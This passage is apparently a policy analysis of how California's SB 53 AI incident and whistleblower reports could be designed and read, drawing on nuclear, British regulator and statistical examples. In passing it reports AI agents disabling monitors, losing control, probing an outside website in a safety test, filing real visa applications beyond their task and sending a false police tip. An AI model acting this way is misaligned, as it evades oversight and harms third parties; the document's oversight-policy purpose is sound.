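The NRC publishes exact figures for named reactor sites, including sites with a single allegation. Its *Statistics on Allegations* tables, updated monthly, also show which sites have open cases, retaliation complaints and substantiated allegations.

The yearly report gives no figures for individual contractors and suppliers, or for most companies that use radioactive materials. They have so few employees and allegations that publishing figures would make it easier for an employer to work out who had complained.

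A frontier developer could fall on either side of this line because it may employ thousands of people, as a large plant does, but have only a few dozen covered employees. The NRC's practice suggests that California's Attorney General might have to combine such small groups or leave them out.

### Britain's duty to say what happened next

California's report most resembles those of British regulators in form. *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2017) require designated regulators, known as prescribed persons, to report every year on the disclosures they receive from workers. The Bank of England's latest report, *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026), lists what each regulator must include: the number of disclosures it reasonably believes qualify for protection, the number on which it decided to take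 further action, a summary of that action, and an account of how the disclosures affected its work. The regulator may not identify the worker or the employer.

SB 53 has no counterpart to the requirement about action. According to *Guidance for Prescribed Persons*, published by the whistleblowing charity Protect, the British government wanted to make the handling of disclosures more transparent and to convince whistleblowers that regulators take them seriously.

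The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, gives one of the fuller accounts. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) records 1,375 new reports, up 22 percent, and these outcomes for the 1,252 cases it closed:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restricting a firm's permissions | 59 | 5% |
| Action to reduce harm, such as a visit or a request for information | 464 | 37% |
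| Informed the FCA's work, without direct action on the report | 662 | 53% |
| Kept for reference, with no sign of harm | 43 | 3% |
| Other, such as duplicates or matters outside its remit | 24 | 2% |

The FCA sees the 22 percent rise as a sign of public trust, but an increase in wrongdoing could also have caused it. The number of allegations within the reports rose by 63 percent, from 2,684 the previous year (Finance Magnates, *FCA Reports 209 Consumer Duty Allegations Among 2,684 Whistleblowing Claims*) to 4,375. This rise is even harder to interpret because the FCA refined its categories in January 2026, which may have split some complaints into more parts.

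The Bank of England counted 257 protected disclosures in the same year, but 176 had come to it from the FCA. Another 35 whistleblowers reported to both regulators directly, and the Bank passed 30 more disclosures to the FCA. Adding the two regulators' totals could therefore count up to 241 disclosures twice, and readers can correct for this only because the Bank explained the overlap.

The Bank also describes three cases without naming anyone. In one, a whistleblower reported that a firm had inflated its profits from new business and that senior managers were pressuring staff to go along. Supervisors used this to direct their work on the firm's governance, and confidentially raised the profit reporting with the firm and its auditors. Readers can learn more about the value of disclosures from even this short account than from the number 257, and California's law would allow similar accounts.

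### Whether the British duty changed anything

The figures vary so much between regulators that they are hard to compare. In 2020/21 the Health and Safety Executive received 9,591 reports and the Environment Agency received 10, according to *Regulator whistleblowing reports shows huge variation in case number and action taken*, by the charity Protect. Protect found the second number surprising, given the damage that environmental wrongdoing can cause. The tax authority, HMRC, said that 8,151 of its 13,640 reports required further action, up from 2,121 of 8,892 the year before, but didn't explain what the action was. HMRC had met the requirement to give a number, but readers could not tell whether anything useful had happened.

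Protect also found that some regulators had used their reports to reflect on their own methods. The General Dental Council closed 21 whistleblowing cases in 2019/20 because it lacked information. It then changed how it first assesses concerns, and the next year it closed none for that reason. This is the best sign that the duty to publish may have improved conduct, but the council might have made the change without it.

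*Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a government-commissioned review by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, drew on 35 interviews, six focus groups, 67 publications and the regulators' yearly reports. It found that disclosures had increased since 2018, but that the data had problems with completeness, accuracy and consistency. Three sectors accounted for 96 percent of the disclosures, and one regulator dominated each sector. The review drew no overall conclusion about the whistleblowing framework and did not assess its individual parts, so there is still no good evidence on whether the duty to publish made regulators or employers behave better.

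They also heard that some sectors, including technology, have no specific regulator to receive disclosures. A British AI engineer with a safety concern may struggle to find the right body to report it to, and the attempt would not appear in any yearly figures.

### A worse company or a healthier one?

The main research on internal report volumes suggests that a company whose staff file 200 reports in a year may be better run than a similar company whose staff file 20. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX and covered 2004 to 2017, according to an article by Welch in Security Magazine.

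According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the researchers measured how actively each company used its system by how many reports employees made, how much information the reports contained and how often management followed them up. Companies with weaker governance, weaker internal controls or signs of manipulated earnings tended to use their systems less. More active use was associated with fewer major lawsuits and smaller settlements, according to a passage from the study in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Stubben and Welch concluded in an earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), that more reports indicate an effort by management to address problems early.

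This is a correlation, and the hotline may not be the cause. Good managers could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits in other ways. The number of lawsuits is also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since some misconduct never reaches a court. And most of the reports had little to do with the dangers that concern AI regulators. According to Fulcrum Inquiry (2019), 55 percent were about human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, and 16 percent were about business integrity. A company that handles harassment complaints well might still ignore a warning about an AI model.

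The finding need not contradict the NRC's view that a high number is a possible warning. The study counted reports inside companies, while the NRC counts complaints from workers who went to the government. Where staff trust the internal system, there can be many internal reports and few complaints to the government.

The two nuclear plants fit this explanation. At Quad Cities, the company's own program received more nuclear safety concerns in 2024 than the year before, so people were raising concerns internally as well as externally, and inspectors found the environment adequate. At Saint Lucie, the NRC received sharply more complaints of retaliation, while the company's program had no such increase. Two plants are limited evidence, but they suggest that a regulator can learn more from internal and external figures together than from either alone. In California, nobody is required to compare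 the disclosures that reach company boards with those that reach the Attorney General.

### Subjects, outcomes, delays and retaliation

The number of complaints was most useful to the NRC when combined with their subject. The 20 allegations at Saint Lucie showed that something might be wrong, and the concentration of concerns in one department showed the NRC where to direct its 75 interview requests. The FCA also publishes the subjects of complaints but, as Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* observes, does not connect them to outcomes. Readers can see what whistleblowers complain about most, but not which complaints lead to enforcement.

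The share of complaints that a regulator confirms is a useful check on volume, but the SEC's report does not include it. In 2024 the NRC substantiated 18 percent of concerns about reactors and 39 percent of those about radioactive materials, with some cases still open. Judging by NRC tables, the agency had substantiated at least one concern in 7 of that year's 21 outside allegations at Saint Lucie by August 2025. Unsubstantiated concerns are not necessarily false, since some are too vague to investigate. The shares also cannot be compared across regulators. The FCA's 42 percent refers to cases that led to direct action, while the Bank of England's 7 percent, or 17 of 257 disclosures, refers to those that helped supervisors manage a risk. The Bank was still assessing 89 others.

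None of the latest reports gives the typical time from disclosure to outcome, although delay affects almost every other figure. The FCA closed 1,763 cases in 2024/25 and received 1,131 reports. According to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), it closed 46 percent of that year's new reports, or about 520, so roughly 70 percent of the closed cases must have come from earlier years. The next year it closed 511 fewer cases, but this followed a drive to clear the backlog and may not reflect less effort. California's total also depends on the timing of reviews, so it could vary in the same way.

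The number of retaliation complaints filed, which the NRC calls discrimination complaints, is among the most revealing figures, but the number substantiated is not. These complaints were the most common type of reactor concern in 2024. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 complaints, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the closed complaints that had passed an initial legal test, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew.

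Workers at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant made six retaliation complaints in 2024, three times as many as the year before. The NRC closed all six without substantiating any, and a third of the workers had chosen not to pursue theirs. A regulator that counted only proven retaliation would have recorded no cases, even though the rise in complaints pointed to a real problem in the operations department.

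## How to read a small count with unknown under-reporting

California's first totals will probably be small, and nobody has measured what share of qualifying AI incidents companies report. Readers can still use simple arithmetic to work out what a small total rules out and what remains possible.

### The count formula

To estimate the published count, start with the number of qualifying events, E, and multiply it by the chance of passing each step on the way to publication:

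expected published count = E × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that the company notices the event, recognizes that it qualifies and reports it. The other two, p₄ and p₅, are the chances that the agency reviews the report in time and includes it in the total.

Each chance applies only to events that passed the steps before it. Multiplying the first three chances gives the reporting rate. The formula gives an expected count, which is the average over many similar years, because the count in any single year varies randomly. It assumes that nothing, such as duplicate filings, inflates the total.

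Small losses at each step compound. If 80 percent of events pass each of five steps, only 33 out of 100 reach the published total, even though no single step works badly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar six-stage funnel for public incident databases and notes that the biases at its stages multiply.

Improving the weakest step usually helps most. Suppose companies notice 90 percent of reportable events, recognize 30 percent of those as reportable, and file reports on 90 percent of the ones they recognize. If the agency reviews and publishes everything it receives, 100 reportable events produce a count of about 24. Fines big enough to make companies file every time would raise the count only to 27. A clearer definition that doubled the share they recognize would raise it to about 49.

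### When the count doubles and the danger falls

Suppose 100 qualifying events happen in one year and 80 in the next, while the reporting rate rises from 10 to 25 percent, perhaps because companies have installed better monitoring.

| | Events | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Year 2 | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Change | −20% | × 2.5 | × 2 |

A legislator who saw only the last column would think the number of events had doubled, when it had fallen by a fifth. The change in the count is the change in events multiplied by the change in the reporting rate (0.8 × 2.5 = 2). When a count doubles, events have increased only if the reporting rate less than doubled.

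A rough estimate of the reporting rate may not be enough. If the legislator knows only that the rate was between 10 and 25 percent in both years, 10 reports could represent 40 to 100 events and 20 reports could represent 80 to 200. The ranges overlap, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel when analysts compare two periods using the same method. If companies reported 10 percent of events every year, the count would still follow the true trend. But the reporting rate is unlikely to be stable in the first years of a new law, when companies are still learning what to report.

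Luck also matters when counts are small. Statisticians often use the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is four reports a year, the model predicts one to eight reports in about 96 percent of years. Even a rise from two reports to six may be chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, eight reports would split at least that unevenly between two years 29 percent of the time.

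### What a zero rules out

Under the Poisson model, the chance of receiving no reports when λ are expected is e^−λ, which is about 5 percent for λ = 3. The chance is smaller when more reports are expected, so a count of zero is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about three expected reports.

The expected number of events is the expected number of reports divided by the reporting rate. If companies report one event in five, three expected reports correspond to 15 expected events.

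| Share of events reported | Most expected events compatible with zero reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 6%, the median for drug reactions | 50 |

A count of zero can rule out a large number of expected events. With 100 expected events and a reporting rate of 10 percent, the chance of a zero would be about 1 in 22,000. But a zero cannot show that nothing happened, and it is not very different from a count of one. If one event in five is reported, a count of zero is compatible with up to about 15 expected events, and a count of one with up to about 24. A legislature that relaxed at zero and held emergency hearings at one would be overreacting to a small difference in the evidence.

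These limits depend on three assumptions:

- Events happen independently and at a steady rate. A faulty model release that causes five incidents in a week breaks this assumption.
- Every event has the same chance of being reported, whatever happens to the others.
- The reader knows the reporting rate. The 20 percent here is invented, and the drug figure may be far from the rate for AI.

The second assumption is the least realistic for frontier AI, because a company is likely to treat all its events alike. Suppose that every event happens at one developer, and that each year its lawyers have a 20 percent chance of deciding to report everything and an 80 percent chance of deciding to report nothing. The average reporting rate is still 20 percent, but the reported count is zero in at least 80 percent of years, whether there were 5 events or 500, so a zero sets no useful upper limit on the number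 of events.

Several years in a row with zero reports are stronger evidence than one, if the assumptions hold. After three such years, the limit falls from 15 expected events a year to 5. But if the same company stays silent for the same reason each year, the second and third years add very little evidence.

Similar arithmetic applies to employee disclosures. If none of 40 covered employees makes a disclosure, the share who would make one in a typical year could still be as high as 7 percent. With no disclosures among 4,000 employees, the upper limit is below 0.1 percent.

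### Estimating the events that nobody reported

An agency with two overlapping lists of events can estimate how many events are missing from both. The method, known as capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If a fifth of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose that companies report 12 incidents, employees report 5, and 2 incidents are on both lists. The companies reported 2 of the employees' 5 incidents, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all incidents, there were 30 in total. This simple estimate tends to be too high for small numbers, and it fails completely if the lists do not overlap. Chapman's formula corrects for this:

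estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. In the example, the estimated total is 13 × 6 / 3 − 1 = 25 incidents. The agencies know of 15 different incidents (12 + 5 − 2), so about 10 are missing. Companies reported 12 of the estimated 25, a reporting rate of 48 percent. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* uses the same calculation to measure how completely doctors report a disease.

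The estimate is very rough with counts this small. An approximate 95 percent range runs from the 15 known incidents to about 41. A single matching error can also change the estimate substantially. If officials overlooked one match and found one incident on both lists instead of two, the estimate would rise to 38.

The method also assumes that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other, which is doubtful here. A company that learns an employee has gone to the Attorney General may quickly file its own report, or employees may see no reason to come forward once the company has filed. The table shows how each reaction changes the estimate.

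| Behavior | Company reports | Employee reports | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists are independent | 12 | 5 | 2 | 25 |
| Two employee reports prompt companies to file | 14 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Employees stay silent if the company has filed | 12 | 3 | 0 | 51 |

The agencies know of the same 15 incidents in every row, but the estimated number of missing ones ranges from 2 to 36. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls cases like the prompted filings "precaptured" and shows that direct referrals between sources can seriously bias the standard estimates. Even without referrals, the estimate would be too low, because a dramatic incident is more likely than a quiet one to reach both lists.

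With only two lists, an agency can't measure this dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three. For AI, the third list could come from press reports. If press coverage often prompted companies to file, an analyst could merge the press and company lists and compare the result with the employees' list. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* similarly combined two interdependent official records of deaths before comparing them with church records.

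Only someone who holds the individual records can do any of this. Readers can't tell from the published totals of 12 and 5 how many incidents are on both lists. The overlap could be anything from 0 to 5, which gives estimates from 77 down to 12. *Capture–Recapture Method for Estimating Annual Incidence of Imported Dengue, France, 2007–2010* matched patients by date of birth, sex, postal code and blood sample date. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be the company, model and date, but an anonymized report leaves out at least the company.

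In California, either Cal OES or the Attorney General would have to share its filings with the other. Officials would also need to exclude employee disclosures about dangers that have not yet caused an incident, and apply the same definition of an incident to both lists. If both lists are empty in the first year, the method cannot produce an estimate.

### How a small total can identify someone

Even when names are removed, readers can combine a small total with what they already know to work out what individual companies filed. This is easiest when there are few developers. If only two companies could have filed and the total is three, each can subtract its own filings to learn how many the other made. Outsiders can also narrow down which companies could have filed, especially once New York publishes its list of registered large developers.

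Companies are even easier to identify when an incident is well known. Suppose newspapers cover an injury caused by a frontier model, and Cal OES then reports one loss of control involving an injury during internal use. Readers will know which company filed it, and may learn for the first time that the company was using the model internally. Readers can also learn about individual companies from a zero. If Cal OES reports no deception incidents for 2026, they will know that the office accepted no such filing from any developer, including OpenAI.

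Readers can also subtract one table from another. If one table shows five incidents at all frontier developers and another shows four at large ones, a smaller developer had the remaining incident, and there may be only one or two candidates. The counts can also come from different sources. If an official tells a hearing in August that the office has received three filings, and the January report lists four, the fourth probably arrived in the autumn, when the press may have been covering a particular company.

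Employees face a greater danger than companies because the employer may know that only three or four people could have made the disclosure, as with an anonymous internal report.

Statistical agencies have standard ways to prevent this. The table applies three of them to the invented year with six filings. That year had four incidents: one theft of weights, one loss of control and two deceptions.

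| Protection | What readers would see | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all figures from 1 to 4 | No count for any kind of incident that occurred, and no total | How many incidents there were, and which kinds were most common |
| Merge categories | Two incidents with death or injury, two without | Whether thieves or a loss of control caused the harm |
| Pool three years | One table for 2026 to 2028, published in January 2029 | Any change within those years, and early warning |

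Agencies that publish thousands of hospital cases can hide figures below five without losing much information. In the AI industry, every figure might be below five. If companies report one in five events, a published zero is compatible with up to 15 expected events. If the agency hides zeros along with other figures below five, readers have to allow for a count as high as four, which raises the limit to about 46.

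Some agencies also add small random amounts to their figures. This works well for a census, but if Cal OES added or subtracted up to two, a true total of four might appear as anything from two to six.

Merging categories probably has the fewest drawbacks for California's first reports. Legislators would still learn whether anyone had been hurt, without waiting three years. Merging protects the source less well if there is only one incident that year, because even the broadest category would contain only that incident.

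### Two public databases as a check

Readers can compare the official totals with two public collections of AI incidents. Both are far larger than any total California is likely to publish, but they mostly cover different kinds of events.

Volunteers submit cases, mainly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The database covers alleged harms and near harms involving any AI system. According to RockCyber, a security blog that quotes the 2026 AI Index, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that these figures can change because the editors keep adding incidents from past years.

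The database also gives each incident a number, so readers can see how quickly it is growing:

| When editors added the incidents | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | About 210 |

The rise does not show that harm grew at the same pace. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July came from Kosovo, where he had looked closely at local news, working backward from the election. In the previous edition, he called the database's work "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

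The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The OECD gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the first half of 2026, 9,218 of them incidents and the rest hazards. By early October, the OECD listed about 18,100.

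Some of these entries describe the same event. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that software may treat later coverage as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

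They also estimated the underlying trend from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's figures. Harmful chatbot responses of this kind rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share of these conversations that produced a harmful response therefore fell from 60 to 33 percent. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. Even so, someone who relied on the monitor's raw entries would have seen a nearly tenfold increase, although harmful responses were probably becoming less common per conversation.

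Press attention can distort a count in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, argues that public interest in AI brings more incidents into the news, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It says under-reporting is probably the much larger effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

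Events inside AI laboratories are especially likely to be missing from the count. A robotaxi crash has witnesses and a scam has victims, but when an agent disables a monitor on its developer's own servers, often only employees know. They may have signed confidentiality agreements, and their company has a legal reason not to record what happened. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that courts could force a company to give its records of AI harms to people who sue it. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and has spent eight years trying to get companies to share such information.

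Internal events sometimes become public. The database includes an AI agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. Other incidents become public because an outside victim reports them. Incident 1828, the newest entry as of mid-November 2026, happened in late October, when agents in a safety test by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. Epoch AI published a report, but it would have had nothing to report if the agents had attacked only the testing firm's own computers. California did not learn that OpenAI had lost control of its agents over 80 times until it started an investigation.

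The databases are therefore most useful for checking individual events. Only 11 of the 148 incidents added from May to July were in Atherton's group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 27 were scams and impersonations, which SB 53 was not written to cover. A researcher could pick out the few incidents that seem to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If there were three and Cal OES reported one, at least two would need an explanation. But a researcher who found none would learn almost nothing about what had happened inside the laboratories.

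## Which decisions the data can inform, and what the reports would need to contain

California began revising SB 53 before either agency had published a yearly report. In November 2026, state agencies proposed wider incident reporting, a shorter deadline, mandatory independent oversight and emergency power to shut down models. Yearly figures could help legislators with most of these choices, but only if the reports contained more than SB 53 requires.

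### What California has proposed

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. He also asked them how to bring outside evaluators into AI companies, verify the companies' safety frameworks and require a "kill switch".

Four outside experts advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which came out in mid-November. The plan would require companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody got hurt, according to Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours who strongly supports it. The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protect contractors and former employees who speak up, according to CalMatters.

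The recommendations that the Governor of California listed when announcing the report concern what companies must do and tell the state. They do not mention the yearly reports, so legislators could adopt all of them and the public might still see only a few totals. The new whistleblower protections could cover a contractor's warning, but the Attorney General's report might still leave it out unless legislators also change the wording that limits the report to "covered employees".

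None of this was law as of 4 December. The legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that bills left over from the previous session died on 30 November. The new Legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December, when members can start introducing bills, then recesses until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra takes over as governor. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session on AI before then, but Micheli thought it unlikely. Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

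A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, so the first yearly report to cover a full year of wider reporting would come out in January 2029. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

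### Widening or narrowing the definition

To decide whether the definition is too narrow, legislators need to know how many serious events fall outside it. They can't get that number from the Cal OES report, which counts only events that meet the definition.

The count can miss incidents like two that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In the other, a different model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither incident seems to qualify under SB 53, because there were no known injuries and no known deception of the developer.

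The visa applications do appear to fit the definition of a "control incident" that three federal agencies published in October as part of voluntary guidance. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. California's legislators will have to decide whether to exclude these cases too.

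They will also have to decide which models to include. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on smaller and open models. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that could adapt its strategy as it spread. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as unsolved.

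Evidence for narrowing the definition would be easier to collect. If Cal OES found that 70 of 80 filings described harmless glitches, legislators would have a good reason to tighten the wording. However, SB 53 does not require the office to publish how many filings it rejected.

Yearly figures are frequent enough to inform amendments to a statute, but a single total is too coarse. Widening the definition would also make new totals hard to compare with earlier ones. If every loss of control counted, OpenAI's 80 cases alone could raise the total from about zero to 80 without any change in safety. Cal OES should therefore publish the count under both the old and new definitions for at least the first year.

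### Setting deadlines

A shorter deadline reduces only the delay after a company discovers an incident. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Suppose the exact dates were 15 July, 25 September and 2 October. Discovery would have taken 72 days and notification another 7. With a 48-hour deadline, the police would have learned of the mistake after 74 days instead of 79.

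Legislators need two figures, the time from event to discovery and the time from discovery to filing. The California report doesn't have to include either. Cal OES can calculate only the total time from event to filing, unless its form asks for the discovery date. If most of the delay comes before discovery, better monitoring would help more than a shorter deadline.

A yearly report is soon enough for this purpose. An average discovery time could mislead, since one incident discovered a year late would outweigh several that the company noticed the same day. It would be better to publish how many incidents took less than a week, a week to a month, or longer to discover.

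Companies also know less about an incident after two days than after 15, so a 48-hour rule would work best with a compulsory follow-up report, which SB 53 does not require.

### Choosing what auditors examine

California now regulates AI auditors, but two laws Newsom signed in September do not require developers to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The November report proposes mandatory independent oversight and suggests that the state might assign evaluations to auditors so that companies do not choose their own. A METR staff member told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

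Auditors cannot check everything, so they would benefit from knowing which safeguards fail most often. If eight of ten escapes started in test environments that someone had accidentally connected to the internet, auditors should begin with network settings. The California report, however, might show only that there were ten losses of control. The form's question about internal use would help a little, but SB 53 does not require companies to state the cause.

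Finding causes takes more work than counting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes fault-tree analysis, in which investigators start from an accident and work backward to the combinations of failures that could have caused it. The federal guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and analyze root causes. Cal OES could compile such analyses into a yearly table of causes, which would be soon enough to plan the next year's audits, but it should tell auditors about an unfixed weakness immediately.

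*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, goes further. It recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, followed by checks that companies have fixed the problem. It notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

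### Funding expertise and sorting the reports

The agencies' budgets should depend on how much work comes in, but the Cal OES report measures how much the office has finished. Suppose a wider definition brings in 80 qualifying filings a year, and each takes two specialists five days. Reviewing them all would take 800 working days, or nearly four full-time specialists at 220 days a year. If the office has only two specialists, they can review 44 filings, and the yearly report will omit the other 36. A legislator might conclude from the low total that the office needs no more staff.

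Reporting the number of filings received, the number reviewed and the time per review would prevent this mistake. Yearly figures suit this decision because California also sets its budget once a year. The office still needs some experts before the filings arrive, because hiring takes time and even a single filing could concern an attack by hundreds of agents.

The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems. The study's summary leaves open how to sort the reports. One workable rule would be to start with reports of ongoing dangers, then move to reports of weaknesses that other developers may share. Severity alone would be a poor guide, because a harmless escape might reveal a flaw in software that every developer uses.

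### Using emergency powers

Yearly totals are far too slow for an emergency, since more than a year can pass before an incident appears in one.

California does not yet have the power to shut down a model. Under the November proposal, officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain the danger itself. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge blocked it.

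Officials would need individual reports from companies, employees and victims within hours. The present 24-hour notice may go to a police department instead of Cal OES, so the law would have to ensure that it also reaches whoever can order a shutdown. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calls for real-time or near-real-time reporting so that analysts can recognize when a type of incident enters a new phase. It also recommends that governments support independent databases as a check on what companies report.

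Yearly figures on how many orders the state had issued, how long each lasted and how many the courts overturned would help legislators judge the state's power to issue orders after officials had used it. The proposal would require Cal OES to investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. Because there will probably be very few orders, a short public account of each investigation would be more useful than the number of orders.

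### A minimum set of published fields

The table proposes ten fields for the yearly reports. A real case supports each one.

| Field | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Filings received and reviewed | Both numbers, and how many filings are waiting | Britain's FCA closed 1,763 cases in a year when it received 1,131 |
| Source | Filings from companies, employees and the public, and how many different people or companies sent them | Two people sent over half of the SEC's tips in 2024 |
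| Type | The legal category and a plain description | Many reports on surgical staplers were probably filed under "staples", where doctors would miss them |
| Severity | Deaths, injuries, damage and systems affected | Storms and other natural events caused 13 percent of EU telecom incidents in 2024 but 35 percent of lost hours |
| Near misses | A separate count, with short accounts | A United crew narrowly avoided the crash that killed 92 people on a TWA flight six weeks later |
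| Internal or external use | Where the incident began, and whether it reached outsiders | The Hugging Face attack started in an internal test |
| Time to discovery | Number of incidents in each time band | Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip |
| Action taken | Investigations, fixes, referrals and penalties | HMRC said that 8,151 reports required action, but not what the action was |
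| Developers covered | The number of companies subject to the law | In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two that had publicly passed the computing threshold |
| Items withheld | The number and the legal reason for each | The FDA kept more than 56,000 reports on staplers out of public view |

Some of the fields also suit the Attorney General's report. For employee disclosures, the most important fields are the number of people who reported, the action taken and the number of warnings still under review.

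Cal OES could start on most of these fields without new legislation, because SB 53 sets only a minimum for both the form and the yearly report. It could also publish how many large developers sent summaries of internal risk, which would help estimate how many developers the law covers without an official register. Compulsory reporting of near misses would need a change in the law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. That definition is probably too broad for a legal duty. The federal guidance defines a near miss more narrowly, as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

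The action field could be the most valuable to other governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have published official records of how they received or handled specific incidents. California could meet that standard by publishing a few anonymous case summaries, but publishing only a total might not be enough.

### Objections to publishing more

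A description of how an agent disabled its monitoring could help someone else do the same. Cal OES can delay such details until the company has fixed the weakness, and in the meantime say that it has withheld an incident for security reasons. Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold most of the fields, since a competitor gains little from learning that an unnamed developer took three weeks to notice an incident. But with so few developers, the ten fields together might identify the company, so the office should publish several small tables instead of one row per incident. It still shouldn't leave publication to the companies. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

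The objection that reporting would punish candid companies is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that a frank report on what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. Anonymous totals add little to that risk, but more detailed filings could add a lot. GovAI recommends testing safe harbors, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. The protection should be narrow, because otherwise a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting the damage. A court could exclude the report itself from evidence but still allow logs and testimony about the same event.

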